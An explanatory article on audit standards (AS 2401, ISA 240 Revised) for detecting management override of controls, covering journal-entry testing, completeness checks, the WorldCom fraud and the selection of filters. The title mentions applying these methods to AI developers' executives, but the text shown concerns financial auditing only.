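# Audit procedures against management override of controls, and their possible use on AI executives' model queries and compute jobs

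## Management override and the tests every audit must include

Management override of controls happens when senior managers bypass their company's internal controls or order subordinates to do so. Fraudulent financial reporting often involves it, and the managers who can do it also prepare the accounts and answer the auditor's questions. Auditing standards therefore require certain tests for it in every audit of financial statements, however honest management seems. The auditor examines journal entries, compares management's earlier estimates with what later happened, and looks into the purpose of significant unusual transactions. US auditors have worked under such rules since the early 2000s. Similar tests of the requests that executives of AI developers send to AI models, and of the computing jobs they start, have so far only been proposed.

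### What an audit checks

A company's financial statements report what it owns, what it owes and how much it earned over a period, usually a year. Investors and lenders rely on these statements but cannot inspect the underlying records, so an outside accounting firm examines the statements and gives an opinion on whether they present the company fairly under the applicable accounting rules. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates these audits for US public companies. Under *AS 1000*, the PCAOB's general standard for auditors, management is responsible for the statements and the auditor for the opinion. The auditor must also be independent of the company, in fact and in appearance.

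A hypothetical small company makes ovens for bakeries. It sells $20 million of them a year, earns $1 million before tax, and repairs for free any oven that fails within two years. Its general ledger holds the balances of all its accounts, and a journal entry records changes to those balances as equal debits and credits. When a bakery buys a $15,000 oven on credit, the entry debits $15,000 to accounts receivable (money that customers owe) and credits $15,000 to revenue. Software makes most such entries as sales go through, but staff type in others by hand, many of them at year-end. Managers can also make what auditors call top-side adjustments, which change the reported figures directly, outside the ordinary ledger entries, for instance while combining the accounts of several subsidiaries.

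Nobody knows in December how many of this year's ovens will break down, but the company has to record the cost of repairs now. So its managers make an accounting estimate, a reported amount that depends on judgement about something uncertain. If they expect repairs to cost 3 per cent of sales, they debit $600,000 to warranty expense and credit the same sum to a warranty liability. A manager who picks 2 per cent instead raises the year's profit by $200,000, and it may take two years of repair bills to show the figure was wrong.

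A misstatement is material when it is large or serious enough to affect the decisions of people who use the financial statements. A $200 mistake in the oven company's stationery account is immaterial, but a $200,000 overstatement of profit would matter to a lender. Under *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the fraud standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), fraud by senior managers is ordinarily material even if the amount would otherwise be insignificant, partly because it raises doubts about the people responsible for the controls.

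An audit aims for reasonable assurance, which means a high but not absolute level of confidence that the financial statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Fraud differs from error in being intentional, and it is harder to detect because someone is trying to defeat the audit. The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the US fraud standard, acknowledges that even a properly performed audit may miss a material fraud. Auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not expected to be experts in forgery. Employees who collude can also give the auditor the same false explanation, which then looks like corroboration.

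### Why a control that stops a clerk may not stop the chief financial officer

Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep its records accurate and its assets safe. Suppose a clerk at the oven company can prepare journal entries, but the head of accounting must approve any above $10,000 before they are posted to the ledger, and the software logs both names. A clerk who wants to invent a sale now needs an accomplice, so the control will stop most clerks.

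The chief financial officer can override the approval procedure because the clerk and the head of accounting both work for her. The company's bank may call in its loan if profit falls below $1.1 million, and profit stands at $1 million. On 31 December she tells the clerk to record a $150,000 sale to a customer who has ordered nothing, and tells the head of accounting to approve it. No oven leaves the warehouse, so no cost offsets the revenue, and profit rises to $1.15 million. The log lists a preparer and an approver, as the procedure requires.

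Paragraph .08 of AS 2401 describes this situation in general terms. Managers can manipulate the records themselves, direct employees to do it or solicit their help, and the controls they override may "appear to be operating effectively". Paragraph .57 gives this as the reason for the required tests. An auditor who tests only the approval control at the oven company will find two names on every entry but won't learn who dictated it. The PCAOB therefore requires the auditor to select and examine specific entries even at a company whose controls over journal entries work well.

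Instead of recording a false sale, she could cut the warranty estimate from 3 to 2 per cent, or sell a truckload of ovens to a friendly distributor on 30 December with an unwritten promise to take them back in January. A footnote to AS 2401 lists all three techniques from past frauds: fictitious entries close to the end of a period, biased assumptions behind estimates, and altered records or terms of significant and unusual transactions. Each required test addresses one of them. The IAASB's longer list also covers software. Managers may alter the reports that would have exposed an improper transaction, change the logic of an application, or use a generic login so that nobody can tell who did what.

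Override can also happen in subsidiaries and small firms. A subsidiary's managers can misstate the whole group's accounts by manipulating the subsidiary's records. In a small firm, one dominant owner may approve everything personally, which the IAASB accepts can make up for weak controls and reduce fraud by employees. That dominance also makes it easy for the owner to override controls.

Both standards describe three conditions that are generally present when fraud occurs, which accountants call the fraud triangle. The first is an incentive or pressure, such as the oven company's loan terms. The second is an opportunity, which can come from absent or weak controls, or from the power to override controls, even strong ones. The third is a rationalization, such as the finance chief telling herself that spring orders will cover the gap and that she will reverse the entry then. The PCAOB notes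 that managers may regard a misstatement as temporary, or as an aggressive but defensible reading of complicated rules. It adds that otherwise honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure, and that the greater the pressure, the more easily they rationalize it.

An auditor can read a loan agreement or a bonus plan and can map who has authority over whom. Of these conditions, attitudes are much harder to observe, as the IAASB acknowledges. An auditor who decided how thoroughly to investigate based on their view of the finance chief's character would be relying on the condition with the weakest evidence.

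### Why the tests do not depend on the auditor's view of management

Professional skepticism is the auditor's duty to keep a questioning mind and to assess evidence critically. The auditor assumes neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, and AS 1000 also requires auditors to consider their own possible bias. The PCAOB's *AU Section 316*, the predecessor of AS 2401, warned against accepting weak evidence "because of a belief that management is honest". The present text warns against assuming either honesty or dishonesty. When the audit team meets to discuss how managers might commit and hide a fraud, however, the PCAOB's *AS 2110*, on risk assessment, requires the team's key members to set aside any belief that management is honest.

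Auditors find it hard to stay skeptical of a pleasant and competent executive whose accounts have been clean for six years. Because skepticism is a state of mind, it is also hard for anyone else to verify, whereas a required test leaves documents that a reviewer can read.

Paragraph 40 of ISA 240 (Revised) requires the auditor to treat management override as a risk of material misstatement due to fraud, however high or low the auditor assesses that risk. Paragraph 47 requires the auditor to perform the tests regardless of that assessment, and then to decide whether the company calls for additional procedures. The IAASB reasons that the level of risk varies between companies but is never zero, and that nobody can predict the form an override will take. Paragraph .57 of AS 2401 likewise applies whatever the auditor's opinion of management. The auditor's assessment still affects the amount of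 work, such as how many entries to examine and which estimates to review, but it cannot remove the need for the tests.

Most companies do not commit material fraud, so most of this effort goes into accounts with nothing wrong in them, which is a real drawback of the rule. The 2002 US standard, in a footnote that the PCAOB still keeps on its website, acknowledges that material misstatements due to fraud are relatively infrequent in published financial statements, but tells auditors not to infer from this that a particular company is free of the risk. If auditors ran the tests only when they were suspicious, they would miss managers who are good at not arousing suspicion, such as the finance chief who has arranged for her staff to give consistent answers. Auditors can also insist on a test more easily when every company must undergo it, because it carries no accusation.

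The rule on improper revenue recognition (recording sales too early, or recording sales that never took place) is weaker than the rule on management override. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* names both among the fraud risks that auditors must consider in particular, but auditors may rebut the presumption that revenue carries a risk of fraud. The IAASB gives the example of a landlord with one property and one tenant. The rent is stable and predictable, managers have little to gain by misreporting it, and an independent firm keeps the accounts. The auditor may conclude that revenue poses no fraud risk there but must write down the reasons. AS 2401 also requires this documentation. For US private companies, the Journal of Accountancy's *Evaluating Fraud Risks Related to Revenue Recognition* confirms that an auditor who understands the company's circumstances may identify no such risk.

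The landlord's auditor must still perform the override tests. A feature the auditor can check, such as a fixed rent, may remove the reason to suspect false revenue, but no such feature rules out override, because every company has someone in charge of its records.

### The three tests

The table gives the paragraphs in which each test appears. A retrospective review compares earlier estimates with what later happened to look for management bias, which is a lack of neutrality in management's judgements, intentional or not. A significant unusual transaction is a significant transaction that is outside the normal course of business or unusual in its timing, size or nature.

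| Test | What it could expose at the oven company | AS 2401 | ISA 240 (Revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing journal entries and other adjustments | The invented $150,000 sale on 31 December | .58–.62 | 48–49 |
| Reviewing accounting estimates for bias, including a retrospective review | The warranty estimate of 2 per cent instead of 3 | .63–.65 | 28 and 50–51 |
| Evaluating the business purpose of significant unusual transactions | The sale to a distributor who will return the ovens in January | .66–.67A | 52 |

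The two standards place the retrospective review differently. The IAASB puts it in paragraph 28, among the auditor's first steps in assessing risk, and returns to its results in paragraph 51. The PCAOB keeps it with the other responses to override.

### From the 2002 standard to the rules in December 2026

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the membership body of the US profession, wrote the standard from which AS 2401 derives, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 99 (SAS 99). SAS 99 replaced SAS 82 and applied to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2002. It is also called AU 316 because it became section 316 in the profession's numbered collection of standards. Congress created the PCAOB after the Enron scandal. In April 2003 the new board adopted a set of AICPA standards on an interim basis, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research,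 Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.

The interim standard has lasted a long time. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2010, the PCAOB moved the material on assessing risk into separate standards, which is why AS 2401 now skips from paragraph .13 to paragraph .52. The section became AS 2401 at the end of 2016. Paragraph .08, the central passage on override, has the same wording in AU 316 and AS 2401, and the current standard still carries the AICPA's 2002 copyright line.

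The international standard has changed more recently. The IAASB issued ISA 240 (Revised) on 8 July 2025, six days after the AICPA proposed an update to its own fraud standard, according to RSM's *AICPA issues exposure draft and IAASB issues new standard on fraud* (2025). Cohn, in *IAASB revises auditor fraud standard*, attributed the revision to growing concern around the world about the auditor's role in detecting fraud. The revised standard applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, which means the 2027 accounts for a company that reports by calendar year. The IAASB has encouraged countries to consider adopting it early, but most auditors who examine 2026 accounts in early 2027 will still use the earlier ISA 240, which already required the same kinds of test.

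The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board has also approved its proposal as a standard, SAS 151, which the institute announced in August 2026 in *New Auditing Standard Clarifies and Enhances CPAs' Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* (2026). SAS 151 takes effect for periods *ending* on or after 15 December 2028, so most calendar-year companies will first be audited under it for their 2028 accounts, though firms may apply it sooner. The major changes that the AICPA lists concern risk assessment, whistleblower programmes and the auditor's response to suspected fraud. The list doesn't include the override tests, and the revenue presumption is unchanged.

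That leaves AS 2401 as the oldest of the texts, and its future is less settled. In May 2026 the PCAOB's new leaders dropped nearly all the rule-writing projects they had inherited, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). In June the board asked the public what it should work on. One candidate, described in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard Setting Priorities for the First Time*, was a study of whether parts of the new ISA 240 could inform changes to AS 2401. By November the PCAOB had a fraud project on its agenda. The project's stated purpose is to consider amending AS 2401, including any changes that new technology may call for, and aligning it with both ISA 240 (Revised) and SAS 151. The staff were still evaluating comments and drawing up a project plan. No amendments have been proposed, so auditors of US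 public companies enter December 2026 under the existing AS 2401.

Which standard applies depends on the company and the country. AS 2401 governs audits of public companies that report to US securities regulators, and of registered broker-dealers. The AICPA's standards cover US private companies, not-for-profit organizations, and federal, state and local governments. The international standard applies where a national body adopts it. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants, for example, approved ISA 240 (Revised) in July 2025 with the same effective date. If the oven company is a private business in Ohio, its auditor follows the AICPA's standards. If it later sells shares to the US public, AS 2401 applies instead. The auditor of a sister company in Kuala Lumpur would follow ISA 240.

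## Obtaining the complete set of journal entries

To test the oven company's journal entries, an auditor first needs a list of them, which someone in the finance department usually produces. Suppose the company made 12,000 entries during the year, and the finance chief's assistant emails a spreadsheet with 11,999, leaving out the invented $150,000 sale. Even an auditor who examined every line of the spreadsheet would miss the fraud.

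The population, meaning all the records from which the auditor selects, has to be accurate as well as complete, because auditors select entries by details such as date, amount and who made them. If the assistant keeps the sale on the list but changes its date from 31 December to 14 October, an auditor who concentrates on year-end entries will probably not select it. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) similarly says that an auditor who has not tested whether a company's list of newly acquired buildings and equipment is complete may be unable to detect errors or fictitious additions.

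### From a typed entry to the published figures

At the oven company, the sales system or a clerk initiates each entry. Once the entry has any approval it needs, the accounting software posts it to the general ledger. At the end of the year, the software produces a trial balance, which lists the balance of every account. Staff combine the trial balances of the parent and its subsidiaries, group the accounts under headings such as "revenue", and draft the financial statements.

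The auditor has to learn this route before testing anything. Paragraph .59 of AS 2401 suggests finding out who can initiate entries, what approvals they need, and whether entries leave a paper record, since staff may create and record them entirely on screen. Under paragraph .60, the auditor must also understand the controls along the route and decide whether they are well designed and actually used. The PCAOB's examples of such controls are entry forms with the account numbers already filled in and automatic reports of entries that fell outside set limits. Paragraphs 35 and 36 of the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) impose similar duties. Paragraph 35 also covers how the company corrects entries, which matters because someone can easily disguise a manipulation as a correction.

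Top-side adjustments come after the ledgers have produced their balances, and many are legitimate. If the oven company sells $2 million of ovens to its own leasing subsidiary, the group has sold nothing to an outsider, so an accountant removes the $2 million when combining the two companies' revenue. Neither company's ledger contains that adjustment, because each company did make its side of the deal. But the finance chief could remove only $1.85 million in the same spreadsheet. Group revenue would then be $150,000 too high, as it was with the invented sale, and there would be no journal entry for the auditor to find.

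Paragraph .58 of AS 2401 therefore extends the test to adjustments that never become formal entries, including changes typed directly into a draft of the financial statements. The company's ordinary controls may not cover these adjustments. To find them, the auditor compares each published figure with the ledger balances behind it and asks for support for every difference.

### Where the duty to check completeness comes from

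Under AS 2401, the auditor selects entries from the general ledger, but the standard's paragraphs on journal entries do not explicitly require the auditor to check that the list of entries is complete. In a PCAOB audit, that duty comes from a general rule about evidence in paragraph .10 of the PCAOB's *AS 1105*. When auditors use information that the company produced, they must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. The information must also be detailed enough for its purpose, so monthly totals would not suffice as a list of entries.

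The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a staff publication without the force of a rule, explicitly applies this paragraph to journal entries. It extends the check to entries that the auditor has imported into analysis software. This is sensible because a transfer can accidentally lose data. A common spreadsheet program holds just over a million rows, and a larger company's ledger can easily exceed that. The staff also list failure to test completeness among the common deficiencies in audits of smaller public companies.

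Paragraph 49(b) of the IAASB's fraud standard requires the auditor to obtain evidence that the list includes every journal entry and other adjustment from the whole period. An auditor who chooses to examine mostly December entries still needs evidence that the list for the full year is complete.

In most audits the two rules should lead to much the same work. AS 1105 lets the auditor test either the list or the controls over it, and that choice needs care here. Journal entry testing is meant to catch managers who bypass controls, so a control that the finance chief can switch off is poor evidence that her department's list is complete. An auditor who relies on the controls has to show that they constrain the finance chief too.

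### Checking the list

The basic check is arithmetic. An account's opening balance, plus everything added to it during the year and minus everything taken out, must equal its closing balance. If the auditor has every entry, the entries should explain the whole change. Here is the calculation for the equipment account of a hypothetical company larger than the oven maker:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
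| Opening balance | 40.0 |
| Net total of the entries supplied | 11.2 |
| Balance that the supplied entries explain | 51.2 |
| Balance in the financial statements | 54.0 |
| Unexplained | 2.8 |

The auditor first confirms that the opening balance agrees with last year's audited accounts, since otherwise a manager could hide the difference there. The auditor then looks up the closing balance in the ledger. If it is $54.0 million, entries worth $2.8 million are missing from the list. If it is $51.2 million, the list may well be complete, and somebody added the $2.8 million afterwards as a top-side adjustment. Either can have an innocent cause, such as a subsidiary whose entries are recorded in a separate system. The auditor repeats the calculation for every account, because the missing amount must also appear somewhere else, perhaps as an expense that is $2.8 million too low.

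The list can reconcile and still be incomplete, because missing entries can cancel each other. In June, a bakery cancels an order for ten ovens that the oven company had already recorded as a sale. The clerk correctly reverses the sale, which reduces revenue and the amounts customers owe by $150,000 each. In December, the finance chief records her invented sale, which adds $150,000 to both. If her assistant deletes both entries from the auditor's list, the missing amounts add up to zero in each account. Every account still reconciles, even though reported revenue is $150,000 too high.

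The auditor may be able to detect this from the entry numbers. Most ledger software numbers entries in sequence, so sorting the list by number would reveal two gaps here. Some gaps are harmless, because many systems use up a number when a clerk abandons an entry, but the company should be able to explain each one. But the assistant could renumber the lines of the spreadsheet, and a search for gaps would not reveal entries missing from the end of the sequence, where a late December entry would be. The auditor therefore needs to get the last number and the total count of entries from the ledger itself.

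The auditor should preferably not depend on the assistant's spreadsheet, because under paragraph .08 of AS 1105, evidence that the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. The auditor, or an IT specialist on the audit team, can extract the entries from the ledger system, or sit beside the company's technician and read the query as it runs. The query should cover every subsidiary and every type of entry, including entries that staff post to December after they have closed the month. A single filter that excludes one user's entries could make the extraction useless. The PCAOB staff describe the use of such specialists as good practice, along with the use of templates for the completeness test that both the partner in charge and a second reviewer must check.

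Even an extract taken directly from the ledger may be incomplete or falsified if the finance chief, or a database administrator who works for her, can delete or rewrite posted entries. So the auditor also examines information technology general controls, which govern who can access a system, change its programs or alter its data directly. A typical test is to obtain the list of people with administrator rights and check whether any of them also prepares journal entries. Another is to read the system's log of changes, after checking who can edit the log.

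The PCAOB has recently given these controls more weight. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), amendments to AS 1105 would emphasize their importance, among other points, and paragraph .10 now refers to them. The PCAOB (2025) confirmed that the amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for companies that report by calendar year, they first apply to the 2026 accounts.

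These checks establish that the auditor has all the entries the company made. They would not reveal an entry that the company should have made but didn't, such as one for a debt that nobody recorded.

### WorldCom

WorldCom, a US telecommunications company, announced on 25 June 2002 that it had misstated its accounts, and filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. Its board asked three directors who had joined after the fraud, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, to investigate. Their *Report of Investigation* (2003) identified more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries between 1999 and 2002. The directors could not interview the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, or the controller, David Myers. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, refused to let its staff speak to them, and they saw only part of Andersen's files. Their account of what Andersen knew is therefore less certain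 than their account of the entries.

Most of the false entries concerned line costs, the fees WorldCom paid to carry calls and data over other companies' networks. WorldCom told investors that these costs stayed at about 42 per cent of revenue, when they typically exceeded 50 per cent. In 1999 and 2000 its accountants closed much of the gap by cutting the sums set aside for bills that had not yet arrived. By the end of 2000 there was little left to cut. Sullivan then had the accountants record part of the line costs as assets, as if WorldCom had bought equipment with the money. An expense reduces profit at once, whereas a company spreads the cost of an asset over the years it will be in use. Beresford and colleagues traced the transfers quarter by quarter:

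| Quarter | Line costs recorded as assets ($ million) | When staff made the entries |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2001 | 544 | 20–24 April 2001 |
| Second, 2001 | 560 | 17 July 2001 |
| Third, 2001 | 743 | 19 October 2001 |
| Fourth, 2001 | 841 | 23–25 January 2002 |
| First, 2002 | 818 | 12 and 17 April 2002 |

The staff made all of these entries weeks after the quarter ended, when they could see how much profit was missing. Without the transfers, WorldCom would have reported a loss in three of the five quarters. In the second quarter of 2001, for example, it reported a pre-tax profit of $159 million instead of a loss of $401 million. A manager booked the first transfer, part of a $771 million entry, from a single page of amounts and account numbers. The investigators found hundreds of other huge entries with no support beyond a Post-it note or a written instruction to make them.

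WorldCom's staff and its auditors called these top-side entries, because headquarters made them without going through the operating units. Unlike the adjustment in the oven company's spreadsheet, they were in the general ledger, so anyone with a complete electronic copy of the ledger had them.

Andersen never got a complete set of WorldCom's journal entries. It asked management each quarter for a list of significant top-side entries, but its files contain no such list. They do record a January 2000 meeting where the manager of financial reporting discussed the previous year's entries, after which the auditors noted nothing unusual. Andersen also asked repeatedly for access to the computerized ledger, and Myers refused. He wrote in April 1999 that Andersen had wanted access for two years and "we would not let them do that". Meanwhile, he, Sullivan and the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, signed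 quarterly letters assuring Andersen that it had received all the financial records. Andersen apparently accepted the refusal and did not report it to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit.

Andersen also had evidence that management was withholding entries. In October 2000, WorldCom employees in Britain told Andersen's London team that headquarters had ordered them to cut $33.6 million from the sums set aside for line costs, and that they had no documents to support the cut. Andersen's US team had asked for entries of this kind but had not received this one. The engagement manager's notes of management's explanation include the words "Forgot to tell us during the year". One known omission is enough to show that a list of entries is incomplete, but Beresford and colleagues found no sign that Andersen asked for the supporting documents or looked for other missing entries.

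A reconciliation would also have shown a discrepancy. Andersen's papers listed $2.7 billion of construction projects that WorldCom completed and moved to other asset accounts in the first nine months of 2001, while a company schedule listed $5.6 billion. The investigators thought the disguised line costs might explain part of the $2.9 billion difference but could not be sure, and they found no evidence that Andersen had tried to explain it.

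WorldCom's books also contain examples of entries that cancel within one account. In April 2001 the accountants recorded $629 million of line costs in an account for long-term assets. Within days they moved $402 million of it to the account for construction in progress and offset the other $227 million by cutting a liability, which left nothing of the $629 million in the first account. The construction account then held $544 million of line costs from the first quarter and, from July, $560 million from the second. In August, Andersen sent WorldCom its plan to test that account. Six days later the head of property accounting personally transferred the first-quarter costs out of it, creating ten fictitious fibre-optic assets of exactly $54.4 million each. A member of his staff moved the second-quarter costs in September. Over the year, $1.1 billion entered and left the construction account.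 If management had supplied a list of the account's entries without any of these, the list would still have reconciled to the year-end balance. The gaps would have appeared only in line costs and in the accounts where the costs ended up, so an auditor has to reconcile all the accounts.

WorldCom's own internal auditors had even less standing than Andersen. They reported mostly to Sullivan, and until 2002 they generally left the financial statements alone. In July 2001 Myers told the employee in charge of the accounting system's security to keep them out of the area that showed headquarters' adjustments, and the employee obeyed. An outside auditor who had tested only whether the system kept out people without permission would have found that it worked very well. It was the controller who decided who had permission. (When KPMG (2003), the firm that replaced Andersen, reviewed WorldCom's internal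 controls, it reported material weaknesses, meaning defects serious enough to let a material misstatement through.)

The internal auditors started a new review of capital spending in May 2002. On 29 May the director of financial planning told them that "prepaid capacity", at about $800 million a quarter, accounted for differences between two sets of figures. Sullivan asked them to postpone the review until the third quarter. They carried on, and Gene Morse, a manager on the team, gained access to the computerized journal entries and soon found the transfer for the first quarter of 2002. On 17 June the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, and a colleague asked the accountant who had made the entry what it was for. She did not know and sent them to her director, who sent them on to Myers. He admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any. WorldCom disclosed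 the entries to the public eight days later.

Morse said the entries were easy to find because they were so large and so round. Robert Pierson, an operations director who had access to the system for another project, had found them in May in about ten minutes. Beresford and colleagues conclude that Andersen could readily have done the same with the ledger. Some of this is hindsight, because both men were chasing a particular discrepancy and Morse knew what the entries were called. Andersen would have started without a lead, in a ledger where one manager often booked entries of between $500 million and $1 billion. Its audits also predated the tests that SAS 99 requires. Even so, its staff had met in June 2001 to discuss how WorldCom's managers might commit fraud, and had named both improper capitalization and top-side entries as significant risks, though unlikely ones. The managers were already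 using that method, but Andersen did not have the records it needed to look for it.

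## Selecting and examining journal entries

An auditor with a complete list of journal entries still has to decide which ones to examine. At an hour each, the oven company's 12,000 entries would take one auditor more than six years. Neither AS 2401 nor ISA 240 (Revised) sets a number to examine. Under paragraph .61 of AS 2401, auditors use professional judgement to decide the nature, timing and extent of the tests, after considering several matters that the PCAOB lists. The IAASB gives a similar list in Appendix 4 of ISA 240 (Revised), as guidance on the requirements in paragraphs 48 and 49.

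### Characteristics of false entries

Both lists include the same five characteristics of false entries. Auditors use these characteristics as selection criteria to pick out entries that might be fraudulent.

One sign of a fraudulent entry is the use of an unrelated or seldom-used account. A manager who credits false revenue must debit the same amount somewhere else. If she debits cash, the ledger will no longer agree with the bank statement. If she debits a real customer's account, the customer may get a demand for payment and complain. The entry is less likely to be detected if she debits an old account that nobody has looked at for years.

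Auditors also look for entries by people who don't usually make them. The finance chief at the oven company has staff to type entries for her, so an entry under her own login may mean that she didn't want them to see it, or that the clerk was on holiday. The IAASB also includes entries by people with administrator rights, who may be able to bypass the approval step.

Journal entries made at the end of the period, or after the books have closed, deserve attention if they have little or no explanation. By then managers know how far profit has fallen short, as WorldCom's accountants did when they made their transfers. A truthful explanation would reveal the fraud, and a detailed false one would name a customer or contract the auditor could check, so it is easier for someone hiding fraud to type "adjustment" or leave the field blank.

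An entry without an account number is suspicious because ledger software normally needs one to post anything. Somebody probably added the entry while preparing the financial statements, when the ledger's approval rules may not apply.

Finally, auditors look for round amounts and amounts that keep ending in the same digits. Prices, taxes and delivery charges produce figures such as $15,847.32, but someone who needs another $150,000 of profit may simply enter that amount. Someone who tries to make invented amounts look irregular may repeat the same ending without noticing.

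Honest entries often have these characteristics too. An accountant types the oven company's proper warranty entry at year-end, and its amount, $600,000, is round and based on an estimate. The invented $150,000 sale, however, looks fairly ordinary. It uses the ledger's busiest accounts, revenue and customer debts. The usual clerk typed it, and the head of accounting approved it. Even the round amount is plausible, because ten ovens at $15,000 each cost exactly $150,000. The late date is the only one of the five characteristics that the entry clearly has, and the clerk could remove any doubt about the entry's explanation by typing "ten ovens".

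### Criteria for a particular company

To pick out the invented sale, the auditor needs to know something about the oven company. Its sales software records nearly all sales automatically, so a manually entered sale is unusual. The terms of its bank loan also give managers a reason to inflate profit. With both facts, the auditor can search for manual entries that increase revenue in the last week of the year, and might get five results instead of several hundred.

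The PCAOB tells auditors to use the assessed fraud risk to choose which classes of journal entry to test and how many entries to examine. The IAASB gives examples of entries that particular pressures might produce. Managers who need to reach a profit target might use auto-reversing entries at year-end, which software cancels at the start of the next period. Companies can use these entries to record December's electricity before the bill arrives, but a manager could also use one to raise profit on 31 December and remove the evidence from the balances on 1 January. Managers who must keep debt below a certain level might subtract assets from liabilities in the balance sheet when accounting rules do not allow it.

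Some accounts also carry more risk than others. Both boards mention accounts with complex transactions or significant estimates, accounts with past errors, accounts that staff have not reconciled on time, and accounts for dealings between companies in the same group. The PCAOB suggests extra emphasis on non-standard entries, such as those for buying another business, because the company's usual controls may not cover them. It also warns that false entries can turn up in other accounts, such as revenue and customer debts at the oven company.

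The PCAOB's staff remind auditors that managers can override automated systems too, which is a reason not to exclude automatic entries, even though they make up most of the ledger and nobody typed them. Suppose the oven company's software adds a warranty expense of 3 per cent to every sale. If the finance chief has someone change the setting to 2 per cent, each $15,000 sale will carry $300 of warranty expense instead of $450. Over $20 million of sales, profit rises by $200,000, and no single entry looks unusual. The IAASB notes that this kind of override may leave little or no visible evidence in the system. A search of the journal entries is unlikely to find it. The auditor would do better to check who changed the setting, or to recalculate the expense from the warranty terms and past repairs.

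### Year-end and the rest of the year

Paragraph 49(c) of ISA 240 (Revised) requires the auditor to select entries and other adjustments made at the end of the reporting period. The IAASB considers manual adjustments made after closing with little or no support to be among the most susceptible to override. In a calendar-year audit, the search should therefore include entries that staff made in January but dated December. In paragraph .62 of AS 2401, which is slightly looser, the PCAOB expects testing "ordinarily" to focus on the end of the period.

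Both standards let auditors decide whether to test entries from the rest of the year. The PCAOB tells them to consider whether to do so, and paragraph 49(d) requires them to determine whether they need to. The finance chief could exploit an auditor who looked only at December. Instead of one $150,000 sale, she could have the clerk record the sale of one non-existent oven each month from February to November. Profit would rise by the same amount, and December would contain no false entry to select. But she would have to hide ten unpaid bills, so the scheme would take more work.

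The IAASB gives two examples of reasons to examine journal entries from throughout the year. One is a fraud scheme that can run for a long time, such as a complicated series of deals with related parties. The other is an outlier that software has found in the data for earlier months. A manager's bonus could also be a reason, because a manager whose bonus depends on second-quarter profit has as much incentive to falsify entries in June as in December.

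### What it means to examine an entry

Selecting the invented sale doesn't help if the auditor then only asks the finance chief about it and records her answer. The PCAOB's staff tell auditors to examine supporting evidence rather than rely on inquiry alone, and to decide whether that evidence corroborates or contradicts the assessed risk. According to the IAASB, supporting documents help the auditor determine why the company recorded the entry, whether it reflects the substance of the transaction, and whether it follows the accounting rules.

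For a sale of ten ovens, the auditor would ask for the customer's order, the delivery note and the invoice, and then look for the customer's payment in the January bank statement. The two names in the approval log don't count as support for the sale. If the finance chief says the ovens left on the 31st, the auditor can check the warehouse records and the haulier's bill. The auditor can also write to the customer directly, because someone who invented the sale may also have forged the order.

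A document can be genuine and still fail to justify the entry. Suppose the customer did sign an order on 30 December, but for delivery in March. The amount is right, but the company has recorded the revenue too early. The auditor also needs to check whether the documents behind top-side adjustments justify them. A printout of the finance chief's spreadsheet proves only that she removed $1.85 million for the sales to the leasing subsidiary, so the auditor has to work out the correct figure from the two companies' ledgers.

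As a separate step, both boards require auditors to ask people involved in financial reporting whether they know of inappropriate or unusual activity in the processing of entries. A clerk who would never volunteer that the finance chief dictated the entry for a sale might say so when an auditor asks her. Her answer could lead the auditor to the entry, but a reassuring answer would not be enough to clear it.

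Good controls can reduce the amount of testing if the auditor has tested those controls, but under paragraph .61 of AS 2401 the auditor must still examine some specific entries.

### The problem of rare frauds

Suppose a larger company makes 1,000,000 entries a year, of which 20 are false. Its auditor can choose between a wide filter, which flags 80 per cent of false entries and 1 per cent of honest ones, and a narrow filter, which flags 50 per cent of false entries and 0.05 per cent of honest ones. Both sound accurate, but nearly everything they flag is honest:

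| | Wide filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| False entries flagged | 16 | 10 |
| Honest entries flagged | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Total flagged | about 10,016 | about 510 |
| False entries among those flagged | 1 in 626 | 1 in 51 |
| False entries missed | 4 | 10 |

The reason is the base rate, which is the share of all entries that are false. Call it *b*, and let *s* be the share of false entries that the filter flags and *f* the share of honest entries that it flags. The share of flagged entries that are false is then

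*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When frauds are very rare, this is close to *b* multiplied by *s*/*f*. Here *b* is 0.00002. The ratio *s*/*f* is 80 for the wide filter, which gives 0.16 per cent, and 1,000 for the narrow filter, which gives 2 per cent. The narrow filter does better because it flags so few honest entries, even though it misses half of the false ones.

At an hour per entry, one person would need about thirteen weeks to examine everything the narrow filter flagged, and more than five years to do the same for the wide one. The extra 9,506 hours of work would uncover six more false entries, or one for almost every 1,600 hours. An auditor might still consider that worthwhile if any one of the six could be large enough to ruin the company's lenders, but most audit budgets could not cover it.

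An auditor with time for only 60 entries should prefer the narrow filter. If the auditor picks 60 of its 510 flagged entries at random, the chance of including at least one false entry is about 72 per cent. The chance is about 9 per cent for 60 of the wide filter's 10,016 entries, and roughly 0.1 per cent for 60 taken at random from the whole ledger. One false entry may be enough to lead the auditor to others, because they often belong to the same scheme. An auditor who discovers that a sale is fictitious will look at every other entry by the people who recorded it.

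The wide filter also makes the auditor's choices harder to document. The PCAOB's staff expect an auditor to give an appropriate rationale for leaving out entries that met the auditor's own fraud criteria. The auditor who examined 60 of 10,016 entries would therefore have to justify leaving out 9,956, and having too many to examine is a poor reason. It would be better for the auditor to reset the criteria using knowledge of the company before deciding which results to examine. Some firms require staff to consult a colleague if they do not test every entry the firm's software selected.

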